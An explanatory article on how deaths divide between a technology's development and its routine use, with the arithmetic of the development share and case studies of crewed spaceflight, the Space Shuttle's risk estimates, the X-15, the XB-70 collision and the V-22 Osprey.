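# Deaths During a Technology's Development and Deaths in Its Routine Use

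## What counts as development, and how the share is calculated

People die while engineers are still testing a new technology, and people die after it has entered ordinary service. How the deaths divide between those two periods differs enormously from one technology to the next. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that the United States flew from 1959 to 1968, killed one pilot in 199 flights, all of them part of a research programme, according to NASA's *X-15 Hypersonic Research Aircraft*. Commercial jet airliners have killed more than 31,000 people since 1959, by the count in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), and nearly all of them died in service. (Boeing leaves experimental test flights out of that count, but the deaths on them would barely move it.)

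*Development* covers everything people do with a system, on the ground or in operation, before its maker or an authority declares it ready for its ordinary purpose. *Routine use* is operation for that purpose after the declaration. The *development share* is the number of deaths during development divided by all the deaths the technology has caused so far. For example, ten deaths in testing and thirty in service give a share of 25 per cent. The share is undefined for a technology that has caused no deaths, because it would be zero divided by zero.

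### Rates, exposure and the two-phase formula

The share alone does not measure how dangerous either period was. Measuring that also requires each period's *exposure*, the amount of activity in which harm could occur, in units such as person-flights (one person making one flight), rocket launches or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A *failure rate* is the number of failures or deaths per unit of exposure.

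How safe a vehicle looks depends on the unit used for its accident rate. Boeing calculates accidents per million departures because accidents correlate more closely with departures than with hours flown, passenger miles or the number of airplanes in service. Flying is most dangerous near the start and end of a trip. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that the same is true of spaceflight. One of the Space Shuttle's two fatal accidents came just over a minute after takeoff, and the other about 16 minutes before landing. A rate per hour would make a two-week orbital mission look far safer than it was.

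Now write r_d for deaths per person-flight in development and E_d for the number of person-flights in development, with r_u and E_u for the same quantities in routine use. Deaths in development come to r_d × E_d, and deaths in use come to r_u × E_u. The development share S is therefore

S = r_d E_d / (r_d E_d + r_u E_u)

Suppose that testing causes one death per 1,000 person-flights and service causes one per million. Suppose also that the test programme runs to 10,000 person-flights and service to 10 billion, a million times as many. Testing then kills 10 people and service kills 10,000. The development share is 10 divided by 10,010, or about 0.1 per cent, even though each person-flight is 1,000 times as deadly in testing as in service.

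Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by r_u E_u reduces it to two quantities. Let R be the death rate per unit of exposure in testing divided by the rate in service, and let X be the exposure in service divided by the exposure in testing. Then S = R / (R + X). When R equals X, half the deaths occur in development. When X is much larger than R, nearly all of them occur in use, even if testing was far deadlier per flight. Counting exposure in person-hours instead of person-flights would change R and X by the same factor and leave S unchanged, because the number of deaths in each phase stays the same.

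If the rates are averages taken from the record, the formula is true by definition. Forecasts made with it are uncertain because they rely on estimated rates, and test programmes are usually too small to estimate those rates well. A programme with one death could easily have had none or three with slightly different luck.

### A high share is not a high rate

*Measures of Risk*, a lesson in a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, distinguishes a mortality rate from proportionate mortality. A mortality rate is deaths divided by the population in which they occurred, while proportionate mortality is the percentage of all deaths due to a given cause. The text's American figures for 2002 show how much the two can differ. Accidents caused 12,569 of the 41,355 deaths among people aged 25 to 34 (30 per cent), but less than 2 per cent of deaths among people aged 65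 and over. Yet the older group was about three times as likely to die in an accident, with 94 such deaths per 100,000 people against 31. Accidents made up a larger share of deaths in the younger group because its members were much less likely to die of other causes.

CDC also warns that because shares must add up to 100 per cent, a low death rate from one cause pushes up the share of every other cause. The same is true of the development share: if two aircraft have identical test records but one is much safer in service, the safer one will have the higher share. A high share can therefore mean many deaths in testing, very little service, or a very good service record, and a reader cannot tell which from the share alone.

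The BMJ's *Epidemiology for the uninitiated* describes a survey of hang-gliding accidents that recommended a ban on flying between 11 am and 3 pm because 73 per cent of the accidents happened in those hours. But if 73 per cent of the flying also happened then, midday was no more dangerous than any other time. The textbook calls this error the "floating numerator", a count of cases without the population at risk. "Most deaths happened in testing" and "most deaths happened in service" are also floating numerators unless they are given with the exposure in each phase.

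The arithmetic behind the airliner record is also used in public health. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, a paper drawing on the Global Burden of Disease study, cites the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's principle that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Rose was thinking about disease, where the many are the general public, but in aviation they are passengers and the few are test crews.

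### Where development ends

All of this assumes a line between the two phases, and there is more than one reasonable place to put it.

The simplest dividing line is approval, the date on which the maker or an authority declared the system ready. The date is public, and nobody can change it after a crash. But officials may declare a system ready for reasons that have little to do with readiness. On 4 July 1982 Columbia landed from the Shuttle's fourth mission, and President Ronald Reagan announced that the fleet would be "fully operational" from the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found two reasons for the early declaration. NASA wanted quick approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. Europe's Ariane rocket had also started competing for commercial satellite launches, so the United States had to market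 the Shuttle to customers.

The Board described the Shuttle of the early 1980s as "in reality still in its early flight-test stage", with operators learning its weaknesses flight by flight while trying to speed up the schedule. In 1975, planners had expected to prepare a returned orbiter for its next launch in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days.

That is an argument for drawing the line by maturity, measured in flights or years of experience. More than two decades after the first Shuttle flight, the Board wrote that all human spaceflight "must be viewed as a developmental activity", because ascent and re-entry are so dangerous and experience is so limited. It compared that experience with aviation's. In the almost fifty years after Sputnik, the first satellite, the whole world launched just over 4,500 rockets towards orbit, and nearly all of them were used only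 once. In the first fifty years of aviation, manufacturers built more than a million aircraft, and most of those flew repeatedly.

Fourteen astronauts died in flight on the Shuttle, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If development ends at approval, all of them died in routine use and the development share is zero, but if it ends at maturity, in the Board's view of it, all of them died in development and the share is 100 per cent.

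The Board's position is good advice to managers, since people who regard every flight as a test are more likely to look for the next fault. It works badly as a rule for counting deaths because accidents are among the main evidence that a system is immature, so each fatal accident becomes a reason to count its own deaths under development. If maturity is defined loosely enough, every death counts as a development death until the technology is so safe that few deaths remain to be counted under routine use. A threshold fixed in advance, such as the first ten flights or the first five years, avoids this circularity. But someone has to pick the number, and a number that suits rockets would make no sense for airliners, which can make ten flights in a couple of days.

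The remaining option is to classify each activity by its purpose, asking whether it was a test. American aviation law takes a similar approach in a federal rule, eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates*, which lists the purposes for which an aircraft may receive such a certificate. Some are plainly development, such as trying out new design concepts, or flying to show that a new type meets the regulations before the authorities approve it. But the list also includes air racing, air shows, crew training, and flying an aircraft that its owner built at home for recreation. A count of deaths in "experimental" aircraft would therefore cover a lot of flying that tested nothing new.

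Classifying deaths by purpose is also difficult because testing continues after approval. For example, after mechanics repair an airliner, a crew may fly it to check the work. Boeing's accident statistics group these maintenance test flights with ferry, positioning, training and demonstration flights. This category accounts for 256 deaths since 1959, less than 1 per cent of the total, so counting it as development or as routine use makes little difference to the share for airliners. The choice could make a large difference for a technology whose crews spend most of their time training.

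The following sections count deaths before a system's approval as development deaths, mainly because the approval date is recorded. Deaths during maintenance checks and crew training on an approved system therefore count as routine use. Where classifying deaths by purpose or maturity would change the result, the sections give that result too. Some technologies, such as the airliner, include many types, each with its own approval date. The development share for the whole technology is the sum of development deaths across all types, divided by all deaths.

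### Deaths and losses

Some of the records below count major losses as well as deaths, because a crash can destroy an aircraft without killing anyone, and a rocket with no crew can explode without hurting anyone. Boeing defines a hull loss as an airplane that an accident destroyed, or damaged and nobody repaired. A fatal accident is one in which someone is injured and dies of the injury within 30 days. A major accident is one that destroys the airplane, causes several deaths, or causes one death and substantial damage. Hull losses and fatal accidents overlap only partly, since 527 of the 1,047 hull losses in Boeing's record involved no deaths, and 125 of the 645 fatal accidents involved no hull loss.

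Deaths outside the aircraft also count. When a UPS cargo jet lost an engine on takeoff at Louisville in November 2025, 3 people died in the airplane and 11 died outside it. The 30-day limit works for crashes because crash deaths usually happen quickly, but it would miss most of the harm from anything that kills slowly, such as radiation.

Counting losses tends to give a higher development share than counting deaths, because test crews are small. If one test crash kills a crew of 3 and one service crash kills 150, development accounts for 50 per cent of the losses but about 2 per cent of the deaths. Either measure is valid, but a comparison between technologies has to use the same one throughout. For uncrewed rockets, the share of losses is often the only one available.

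### Cancelled and young technologies

Two features of the development share can mislead anyone who lines up technologies side by side.

If a project ends before it enters routine use, E_u is zero, so any death makes the share 100 per cent. The share would be the same for an aircraft that killed one person in a decade of careful testing as for one that killed its crew on the first flight. Cancelled projects are also not a random sample, since a fatal test accident can be the reason for the cancellation. A list of technologies with very high shares will therefore include some that never entered routine use.

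A young technology has a milder version of the same problem. If anyone died in testing, its share is 100 per cent from the day it enters service until the first death in use. After that, the share can only fall unless someone dies in the development of a new version. The table shows how the share changes as service accumulates, using the earlier example in which testing is 1,000 times as deadly per person-flight as routine use.

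| Person-flights in service for each one in testing | Development share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The technology is equally safe in every row of the table, and only its age changes. In practice, failure rates in service usually fall as operators find and correct faults (reliability growth), so the share tends to drop faster at first and more slowly later than it does in the table. If nobody died in testing, the first death in service sets the share at zero. Comparing the shares of a five-year-old technology and a sixty-year-old one mostly compares their ages. It is fairer to compare them after similar amounts of use, or to compare the rates.

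This matters most to people who use old records to forecast a new technology, such as artificial intelligence. They start from a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. A forecaster who uses experimental rocket planes as the reference class will expect nearly all the deaths to occur in testing, while one who uses airliners will expect almost none to.

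## Crewed spaceflight: deaths in tests, training and missions

The usual list of people killed in crewed spaceflight programs contains thirty astronauts, cosmonauts, test pilots and trainees. Nineteen of them died during five of the 417 crewed spaceflights that had taken place by 24 November 2026, when China launched Shenzhou 24. The other eleven died in tests or training.

| Date | Accident | Deaths | Phase, by approval date |
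|---|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | Valentin Bondarenko, fire in a pressure chamber | 1 | Development |
| October 1964 | Theodore Freeman, jet crash | 1 | Training |
| February 1966 | Elliot See and Charles Bassett, jet crash | 2 | Training |
| January 1967 | Apollo 1, fire in a ground test | 3 | Development |
| April 1967 | Soyuz 1, parachute failure | 1 | Development |
| October 1967 | Clifton Williams, jet crash | 1 | Training |
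| November 1967 | X-15, breakup in flight | 1 | Development |
| December 1967 | Robert Lawrence, jet crash | 1 | Training |
| June 1971 | Soyuz 11, loss of cabin air | 3 | Routine use |
| January 1986 | Challenger, breakup during launch | 7 | Routine use |
| July 1993 | Sergei Vozovikov, drowning | 1 | Training |
| February 2003 | Columbia, breakup during re-entry | 7 | Routine use |
| October 2014 | SpaceShipTwo, breakup in a test flight | 1 | Development |

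The six deaths labelled "Training" did not involve a spacecraft. Five people died in crashes of ordinary jets, and Vozovikov drowned in the Black Sea while practising water recovery. The list omits ground workers, such as the three technicians who suffocated in nitrogen inside Columbia less than a month before the first Shuttle launch.

### The deaths in development

Three of the seven development deaths occurred on 27 January 1967, when a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew during a countdown rehearsal on the launch pad. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) attributes the fire to a probable electrical arc from a wire near the cabin floor. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes ordinary materials burn fiercely. NASA had also used pure oxygen in its Mercury and Gemini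 capsules, and the success of those flights hid the danger.

The ground crew needed almost five minutes to open the Apollo 1 hatch. Engineers had designed it after an earlier type of hatch blew open too soon on a Mercury capsule floating in the Atlantic in 1961. That capsule sank, and its pilot, Gus Grissom, nearly drowned. Grissom was one of the three astronauts who died in the Apollo 1 fire.

Soyuz 1 is the clearest case of a spacecraft that flew before it was ready. According to Barth and colleagues, Soviet engineers had identified more than 100 critical problems, and three uncrewed flights had failed. The Soviet Union, trying to regain its lead over the Americans, launched anyway with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov. The main and reserve parachutes both failed on the way down. A baking process used on the heat shield had damaged the parachute container.

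Inspectors later found the same damage on Soyuz 2. Officials had considered launching it to rescue Komarov. If they had, its crew of three would very likely have died as well.

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane for carrying tourists to the edge of space. It had a tail section that pilots raised to slow the descent. On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the tail moved too early and the vehicle broke apart, killing the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury. The pilot, Peter Siebold, fell about 15 kilometres in a thin flight suit and survived.

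The X-15 death occurred in a programme whose only purpose was research. Bondarenko's death is harder to classify. He was training for Vostok, the first Soviet crewed spacecraft, when he dropped an alcohol-soaked cloth on a hotplate during a 15-day endurance experiment in an oxygen-rich chamber. He died three weeks before Yuri Gagarin flew. The table counts his death under development because the experiment was part of preparing people for the spacecraft, although no Vostok was involved.

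Barth and colleagues observe that each of the programmes they studied began with a tragedy or a near-tragedy. But they picked their eight cases from flight tests and early operations, so the study cannot show that early flights were deadlier than later ones.

### Six ways to count the same deaths

The remaining 17 people died on vehicles already in service. On Soyuz 11, a valve opened as the crew's capsule separated from the rest of the spacecraft, and the air escaped. The three cosmonauts, who were returning from three weeks aboard a space station, are still the only people to have died above 100 kilometres. On Challenger, a booster seal failed in cold weather. On Columbia, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and punctured the wing, and the hole let in hot gas during re-entry.

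Excluding the six training accidents, 7 of 24 deaths (29 per cent) occurred during development. Other defensible ways of counting give very different percentages.

| Rule | Development | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval date, training accidents left out | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Training accidents added as routine use | 7 | 30 | 23% |
| Training accidents added as development | 13 | 30 | 43% |
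| Soyuz 11 moved to development | 10 | 24 | 42% |
| Fatal accidents counted instead of deaths | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Shuttle moved to development | 21 | 24 | 88% |

It seems best to leave out the training accidents. A jet crash is evidence about the safety of jets, and astronauts would have flown them whatever spacecraft they were waiting for. Soyuz 11 is harder to classify because it was only the tenth crewed flight of its type, and Soyuz has no approval date as clear as the American announcement about the Shuttle.

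Counting accidents more than doubles the share, because the Shuttle carried seven people and the test vehicles carried at most three.

The pooled figure of 29 per cent does not describe any single vehicle well. The share of crew deaths that occurred in development is 100 per cent for Apollo and SpaceShipTwo, 25 per cent (one of four) for Soyuz, and zero for the Shuttle.

### The Shuttle's disputed status

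The Shuttle's share is zero only because President Reagan's 1982 announcement counts as its approval. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board disputed that announcement. Its executive summary, excerpted on Spaceflight Now, listed "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident that killed the crew.

The presidential commission on Challenger similarly concluded in 1986 that the drive to declare the Shuttle operational had put enormous pressure on the system and stretched its resources to the limit. It also found that the engineers who operated the booster joint did not understand its design well, and that nobody had tested the joint adequately.

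If the Board is right, the 14 Shuttle deaths count as development deaths, and development's share of the total rises from 29 to 88 per cent. Only the three Soyuz 11 deaths remain in routine use. If all human spaceflight is developmental, as the Board also stated, those three count as development deaths too, and none remain in routine use.

The arguments for the Board's view are strong and mostly about engineering. But the Shuttle was also doing its ordinary job on both fatal flights. Challenger carried a schoolteacher, and Columbia was returning from a two-week mission. Forecasters should count these as deaths in use if they want to know whether people die once a system is doing the job it was built for, and as deaths in development if they want to know whether people die while engineers are still finding the main faults.

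### Two official safety records

American law requires companies that sell seats on spacecraft to tell each passenger how safe such vehicles have been. The figures come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches. The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) lists 419 American flights up to 20 December 2025, with 1,360 people aboard. Five of those flights ended in what the agency calls a catastrophic failure, meaning that someone died or suffered a serious injury. Those failures killed 16 people and seriously injured 4 others.

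The FAA counts an astronaut again on each new mission, so the 1,360 "people" are person-flights. One death per 85 person-flights is therefore not comparable with another common figure, that 2.4 per cent of everyone who has flown in space died on a spaceflight. The 419 American flights outnumber the 417 for the whole world because the FAA includes 169 flights of the X-15. The worldwide list includes only the 13 X-15 flights that climbed above 80 kilometres, the American boundary of space.

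The FAA's rules set up two records that differ in which development flights they count. The human spaceflight record, which includes 1,360 people, covers every flight with someone aboard, whether before, during or after "vehicle verification". Verification is the stage at which an operator shows, partly through flight tests, that the vehicle works as intended before any passengers board. The vehicle safety record covers flights with and without people, but only from verification onwards. A crash on a crewed test flight before verification would therefore count only in the first record.

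Both approaches are reasonable. The vehicle record is arguably more relevant to someone buying a ticket, because faults that the maker fixed before verification may have little bearing on the safety of today's flight. But that record doesn't show how many people died in testing.

The FAA's human spaceflight record leaves out accidents in which nobody intended to launch, so it excludes the three astronauts who died in the Apollo 1 ground test. The X-15 pilot and Alsbury died during development, and they account for 13 per cent of the 16 deaths in the record. Adding the Apollo 1 deaths roughly doubles the development share, to 5 of 19, or 26 per cent.

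### The risk on each Shuttle flight

Two accidents in 135 flights are too few to show how the Shuttle's risk changed over thirty years. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA analyst Teri Hamlin instead estimated the change using the Shuttle's *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and adds up their probabilities. The latest version, made after the Columbia accident, included what engineers had learned from both disasters and all the flights in between. Hamlin adjusted the model to match the design and procedures in use at key flights and calculated the chance of losing the crew and vehicle on each. The results estimate how dangerous those flights actually were, regardless of what people believed at the time.

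*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the results. The risk on the first flight, in April 1981, was about 1 in 12. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40 per cent, and smaller reductions followed.

The risk jumped by about 80 per cent with mission STS-88 in December 1998. NASA had stopped using the gas Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, and more pieces of foam began to hit the orbiter. Changes after the Columbia accident lowered the risk again, by about 35 per cent.

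Hamlin describes the Shuttle's risk as falling in steps, unlike the smooth decline that engineers usually expect from reliability growth. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. It fell sharply only after disasters had made those sources obvious.

*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives slightly different numbers, taken from a Florida Today report on an internal NASA assessment. The chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

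The 24 safe landings before the loss of Challenger are consistent with such high estimates but don't confirm them. At those rates, one would expect about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. Chance would produce one loss or none about a quarter of the time. The model is also limited because it describes a generic mission that docks with the International Space Station, which did not exist in 1981, and can include only the dangers that someone had thought of by the end of the programme.

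NASA accepted extra risk from some changes to the Shuttle. A follow-up article with the same main title, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), covers the increases in risk. In some cases NASA gave up safety margin for better performance, and it also disabled the ejection seats. An engine upgrade raised the risk unintentionally.

The seats had protected the two-person crews of the four test flights. The official report on Challenger, as quoted by Big Think, explains that NASA provided no means of escape on later flights because it had concluded that "after the test flights, all unknowns would be resolved". NASA thus removed one of the few protections crews would have if that conclusion was wrong. It is not clear that the seats would have saved anyone on Challenger, but the decision raised the estimated risk just as the shuttle was supposedly becoming safe enough for routine use.

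### What NASA and its contractors believed at the time

Official estimates were far lower than Hamlin's. Benjamin and colleagues collected most of those below in a longer version of the 2014 paper. The two undated figures come from Pearlman.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Early flights | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Early flights | NASA engineers | about 1 in 100 |
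| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house assessment, limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope assessments | 1 in 61 (or 1 in 161) to 1 in 90 |

(The two versions of the paper disagree about one figure in the last row.)

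If the true risk on the early flights was about 1 in 10, the managers underestimated it by a factor of 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of ten. Weatherwax's estimate was the closest, within a factor of about four. The 1998 analysis gave a lower risk than any other formal assessment since 1982, although the new foam process was increasing the risk that year.

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme in 2011, was partly right when he told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time". Nobody in 1981 could have built Hamlin's model, because it depends on two accidents that had not happened yet. But an estimate of 1 in 35, which would have been alarming enough, was available by 1983.

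Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the risk could have been predicted at the time. In Hamlin's figures, they replaced the probabilities for the two causes of disaster, booster failure and debris strikes, with the much lower values that applied at the end of the programme. The result is roughly what a careful assessment would have found without hindsight from the accidents. The actual risk was about five times this estimate just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and still about three times the estimate before the 87th.

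They call such risks "unknown or underappreciated", and the two behind the Shuttle accidents were clearly underappreciated. Engineers knew before the accidents that the booster seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) includes NASA's own list of close calls. Gas-sealing problems in the boosters had turned up on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, including the ten most recent. The heat shield had burned through at one spot on a 1985 mission, and eight other flights before the Columbia accident had significant heat-shield problems.

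Each safe landing made these faults look more tolerable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that in the years before Challenger, managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had succeeded. The same thing had happened with pure oxygen before the Apollo fire. A safe flight is evidence of safety, but if a seal leaks during the flight, the leak is also evidence of a fault.

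### What four test flights could show

The Shuttle's test programme was short, and all of its orbital flights carried crews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how NASA tested the engines, boosters, tank and orbiter separately on the ground and relied on analytical models to certify the combination. Earlier American spacecraft had flown to orbit without a crew first, but the Shuttle carried two astronauts the first time the whole system was launched.

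That flight did expose a serious fault. When the boosters ignited, they produced a pressure wave about four times as strong as predicted. Engineers had underestimated it because they had checked their models against data from a much smaller missile motor. The wave buckled a strut supporting a propellant tank, and Barth and colleagues call the damage nearly catastrophic. NASA added a better water spray system to absorb the wave on later launches.

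A few test flights can reveal faults like this one, which appear every time the engines light, but faults that depend on cold weather or on where a piece of foam hits can stay hidden for years.

Four successful test flights are also weak evidence of the overall risk. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance that all four landed safely. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 100, NASA would have needed about 300 flights in a row without a loss, more than twice as many as the Shuttle made.

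The small number of test flights also explains the Shuttle's development share of zero. The four tests carried 8 people, while the FAA counts 852 person-flights for the whole programme, leaving 844 in routine use. If the tests had been as deadly per person as the later flights, about 1 per cent of the deaths would have fallen in development. If each person on the tests had instead faced a 1 in 12 risk of death, and the later flights had kept their actual rate of 14 deaths in 844 person-flights, the expected share would still be only about 5 per cent. Even tests that dangerous would probably have caused no deaths.

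The studies differ on how quickly the danger fell afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the Shuttle's estimated risk, with the chance of loss on flight *n* equal to 0.13 × e^(−0.018*n*). This risk halves about every 40 flights and falls by only 7 per cent over four test flights. Hamlin's stepwise decline is probably closer to what happened. The curve starts at about 1 in 8, well above the estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight, and falls by more than a third over the 25 flights in which Hamlin found hardly any improvement.

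Soyuz fits the idea of a dangerous early period better. Two of its first ten crewed flights killed their crews, and none of the nearly 150 since then has killed anyone. That record is partly due to the escape system, which in 1983 pulled two cosmonauts away from a burning rocket two seconds before it exploded. Still, nearly 150 flights without a death are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 1 in 50 per flight, so Soyuz may be less safe than its five decades without a death suggest.

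Benjamin and colleagues suggest that planners of a new system built under the same kind of pressure as the Shuttle assume that the unseen risk is about four times the calculated risk. Planners can drop that allowance after at least 125 flights (the Shuttle made 135 before NASA retired it), provided the risk has clearly levelled off.

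## Research and military aircraft: the X-15, the XB-70 and the V-22 Osprey

Michael Adams died in an X-15 in November 1967. He is counted among the 19 people who died on crewed spaceflights, because his last flight climbed above 80 kilometres, but he is also one of many pilots who died testing aircraft. Aircraft records should give more reliable figures than spacecraft records because aircraft usually fly far more often, but the X-15 and the XB-70, two American research aircraft of the 1960s, provide very few. The V-22 Osprey, a military transport that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane, is more useful. Nearly as many people have died in its development as in its service.

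### The last flight of Michael Adams

A B-52 bomber carried each X-15 under its wing and dropped it. The pilot then fired the rocket engine for a minute or two, coasted to the top of an arc and glided down to a dry lake bed. On 15 November 1967 Adams, an Air Force major, flew the third of the three X-15s on the programme's 191st flight. It was the only X-15 with advanced pilot displays and an adaptive flight control system, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA paper on the crash. Such a system adjusts how strongly the controls respond as speed and air density change.

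Several things went wrong, and probably none alone would have killed Adams. An electrical disturbance during the climb interfered with the controls and added to his workload. Near the top of the arc, the nose drifted away from the direction of travel. Adams apparently misread an instrument that could display either of two quantities, and his corrections turned the nose further away. He may also have had vertigo. Other X-15 pilots had felt it too, and none wanted to be grounded, so Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that Adams may have played down how bad his was. Controllers on the ground had no display of the aircraft's heading, so they could not tell him that he was flying sideways.

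The X-15 went into a spin at about 230,000 feet (70 kilometres) and close to five times the speed of sound, then came out of the spin into a dive. According to The Aviationist's *That time an X-15 rocket plane entered hypersonic spin at Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive control system set the aircraft oscillating as the air thickened, and the pitching grew until aerodynamic forces broke it into several pieces. According to NASA, the vertical forces exceeded 15 g in both directions by the time the aircraft neared 65,000 feet. It broke up 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch.

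The accident board recommended putting a heading display in the control room and medically screening future X-15 pilots for sensitivity to vertigo. NASA also gave controllers an attitude indicator so they could see which way the aircraft was pointing.

### One death in 199 flights

NASA's fact sheet *The X-15* (2004) confirms the total of 199 flights, eight of which came after the crash, according to Popular Science. Crews tried to make a 200th flight but never got the aircraft into the air.

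Each X-15 flight carried one person, so the death rate was 1 in 199, or 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36, a more than 200-fold difference. If the true risk were 1 in 199 per flight, a programme of this length would have no deaths 37 per cent of the time and two or more 26 per cent of the time.

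The Space Shuttle's death rate in routine use, 14 deaths in 844 person-flights or 1 in 60, falls inside that interval. The experimental X-15 looks about three times safer than the Shuttle, which NASA had declared operational, but the X-15 program had only one death, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Two earlier crashes narrow the range. In November 1959 Scott Crossfield, the manufacturer's test pilot, landed an X-15 heavy with propellant after an engine fire, and its fuselage broke behind the cockpit. In November 1962 an engine that would not go above 30 per cent power forced Jack McKay to land the same aircraft at Mud Lake, Nevada. The landing gear collapsed and the X-15 rolled over, injuring McKay badly. Both he and the aircraft flew again. Adding these to Adams's accident gives three serious crashes in 199 flights, with an interval from 1 in 320 to 1 in 23. This range is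 much narrower, at about fourteen-fold, but it covers the chance of a crash, not the chance of dying in one.

The X-15's development share is 100 per cent, because the aircraft never entered ordinary service. Adams's death is better counted under development because he was flying an aircraft built to find out what happens at the edge of its abilities, which is clearly testing. His death could also be counted as routine use, making the share zero, since research was the X-15's ordinary purpose, Crossfield had already made the proving flights, and Adams was carrying experiments in the programme's ninth year.

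### The XB-70 collision

The XB-70 Valkyrie was a six-engined bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. The United States gave up on building a fleet and kept two prototypes for research. On 8 June 1966, one flew with four other aircraft over the Mojave Desert for a photograph. All five had General Electric engines, and the pictures were for the company's publicity campaign, according to This Day in Aviation's *8 June 1966*. Time magazine reported that General Electric had persuaded Air Force officers to approve the session.

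Joe Walker, a NASA test pilot who had also flown the X-15, was flying an F-104 fighter beside the XB-70's right wing. The Air Force investigation, as summarised by the Super Sabre Society, found that he could not have seen that wing without looking back uncomfortably over his left shoulder. He was probably holding his position by watching the bomber's fuselage. The F-104 pitched up and tore through the wingtip, then rolled upside down across the top of the bomber and sheared off both of its vertical tails. According to the X-Hunters' *XB-70A accident*, the bomber flew straight and level for another 16 seconds before it went out of control. Walker and the bomber's co-pilot, Carl Cross, died. The bomber's pilot, Al White, ejected and survived with severe injuries.

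These are development deaths if development ends at approval, because nobody ever approved the XB-70 for service. They are harder to classify by purpose. The photo session tested nothing, but CLUI's *XB-70 June 8, 1966*, a page by an American group that documents landscapes, notes that it followed a scheduled test mission. The collision happened about a minute after the film cameras had stopped. Walker's death is also harder to classify because he was flying an F-104, a type that had been in service since 1958.

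It still seems right to count both, because formation flying is part of a test programme even when the purpose of the flight is advertising. Chase planes and camera planes often fly alongside test aircraft, which creates a risk of collision. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents* lists two more such collisions. In September 1994 a Tu-134 on photo-chase duty hit a bomber in Russia, and 8 people died. In February 1995 a prototype of the An-70 transport hit its chase plane near Kiev, and 7 people died.

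The decision makes only a limited difference. If the two deaths are included, the XB-70's development share is 100 per cent by definition, like the X-15's. If they are excluded, there are no deaths from which to calculate a share.

### The Osprey's 65 deaths

The Osprey has a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors and their engine housings, called nacelles, tilt upwards for take-off and forwards for cruising. The aircraft first flew in 1989, and the Marine Corps declared it ready for initial operations in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counts 65 deaths up to July 2025, of which 30 came before that declaration and 35 after it, so 46 per cent occurred during development.

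| Date | Place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | | |
| July 1992 | Quantico, Virginia | Nacelle fire and engine failure | 7 |
| April 2000 | Marana, Arizona | Loss of lift in a fast descent | 19 |
| December 2000 | Near Jacksonville, North Carolina | Hydraulic leak, then a software error | 4 |
| **Routine use** | | | |
| April 2010 | Afghanistan | Fast, poorly flown night approach (cause disputed) | 4 |
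| July 2011 | Afghanistan | Crew chief's fall from the aircraft | 1 |
| April 2012 | Morocco | Pilot error | 2 |
| October 2014 | Arabian Sea | Power loss after take-off from a ship | 1 |
| May 2015 | Hawaii | Dust in an engine, hard landing | 2 |
| August 2017 | Off Australia | Collision with a ship | 3 |
| March 2022 | Norway | Steep turns at low altitude | 4 |
| June 2022 | California | Clutch failure on both sides | 5 |
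| August 2023 | Melville Island, Australia | Crash during an exercise | 3 |
| November 2023 | Off Japan | Gearbox failure | 8 |

The ten service accidents in the table account for 33 deaths, two fewer than the official 35. The Congressional Research Service attributes 23 of its 35 to the Marine Corps and 12 to the Air Force. The table also has 12 for the Air Force but only 21 for the Marine Corps, so both missing deaths are from the Marine Corps count. Using 33 instead of 35 would raise the share to 48 per cent.

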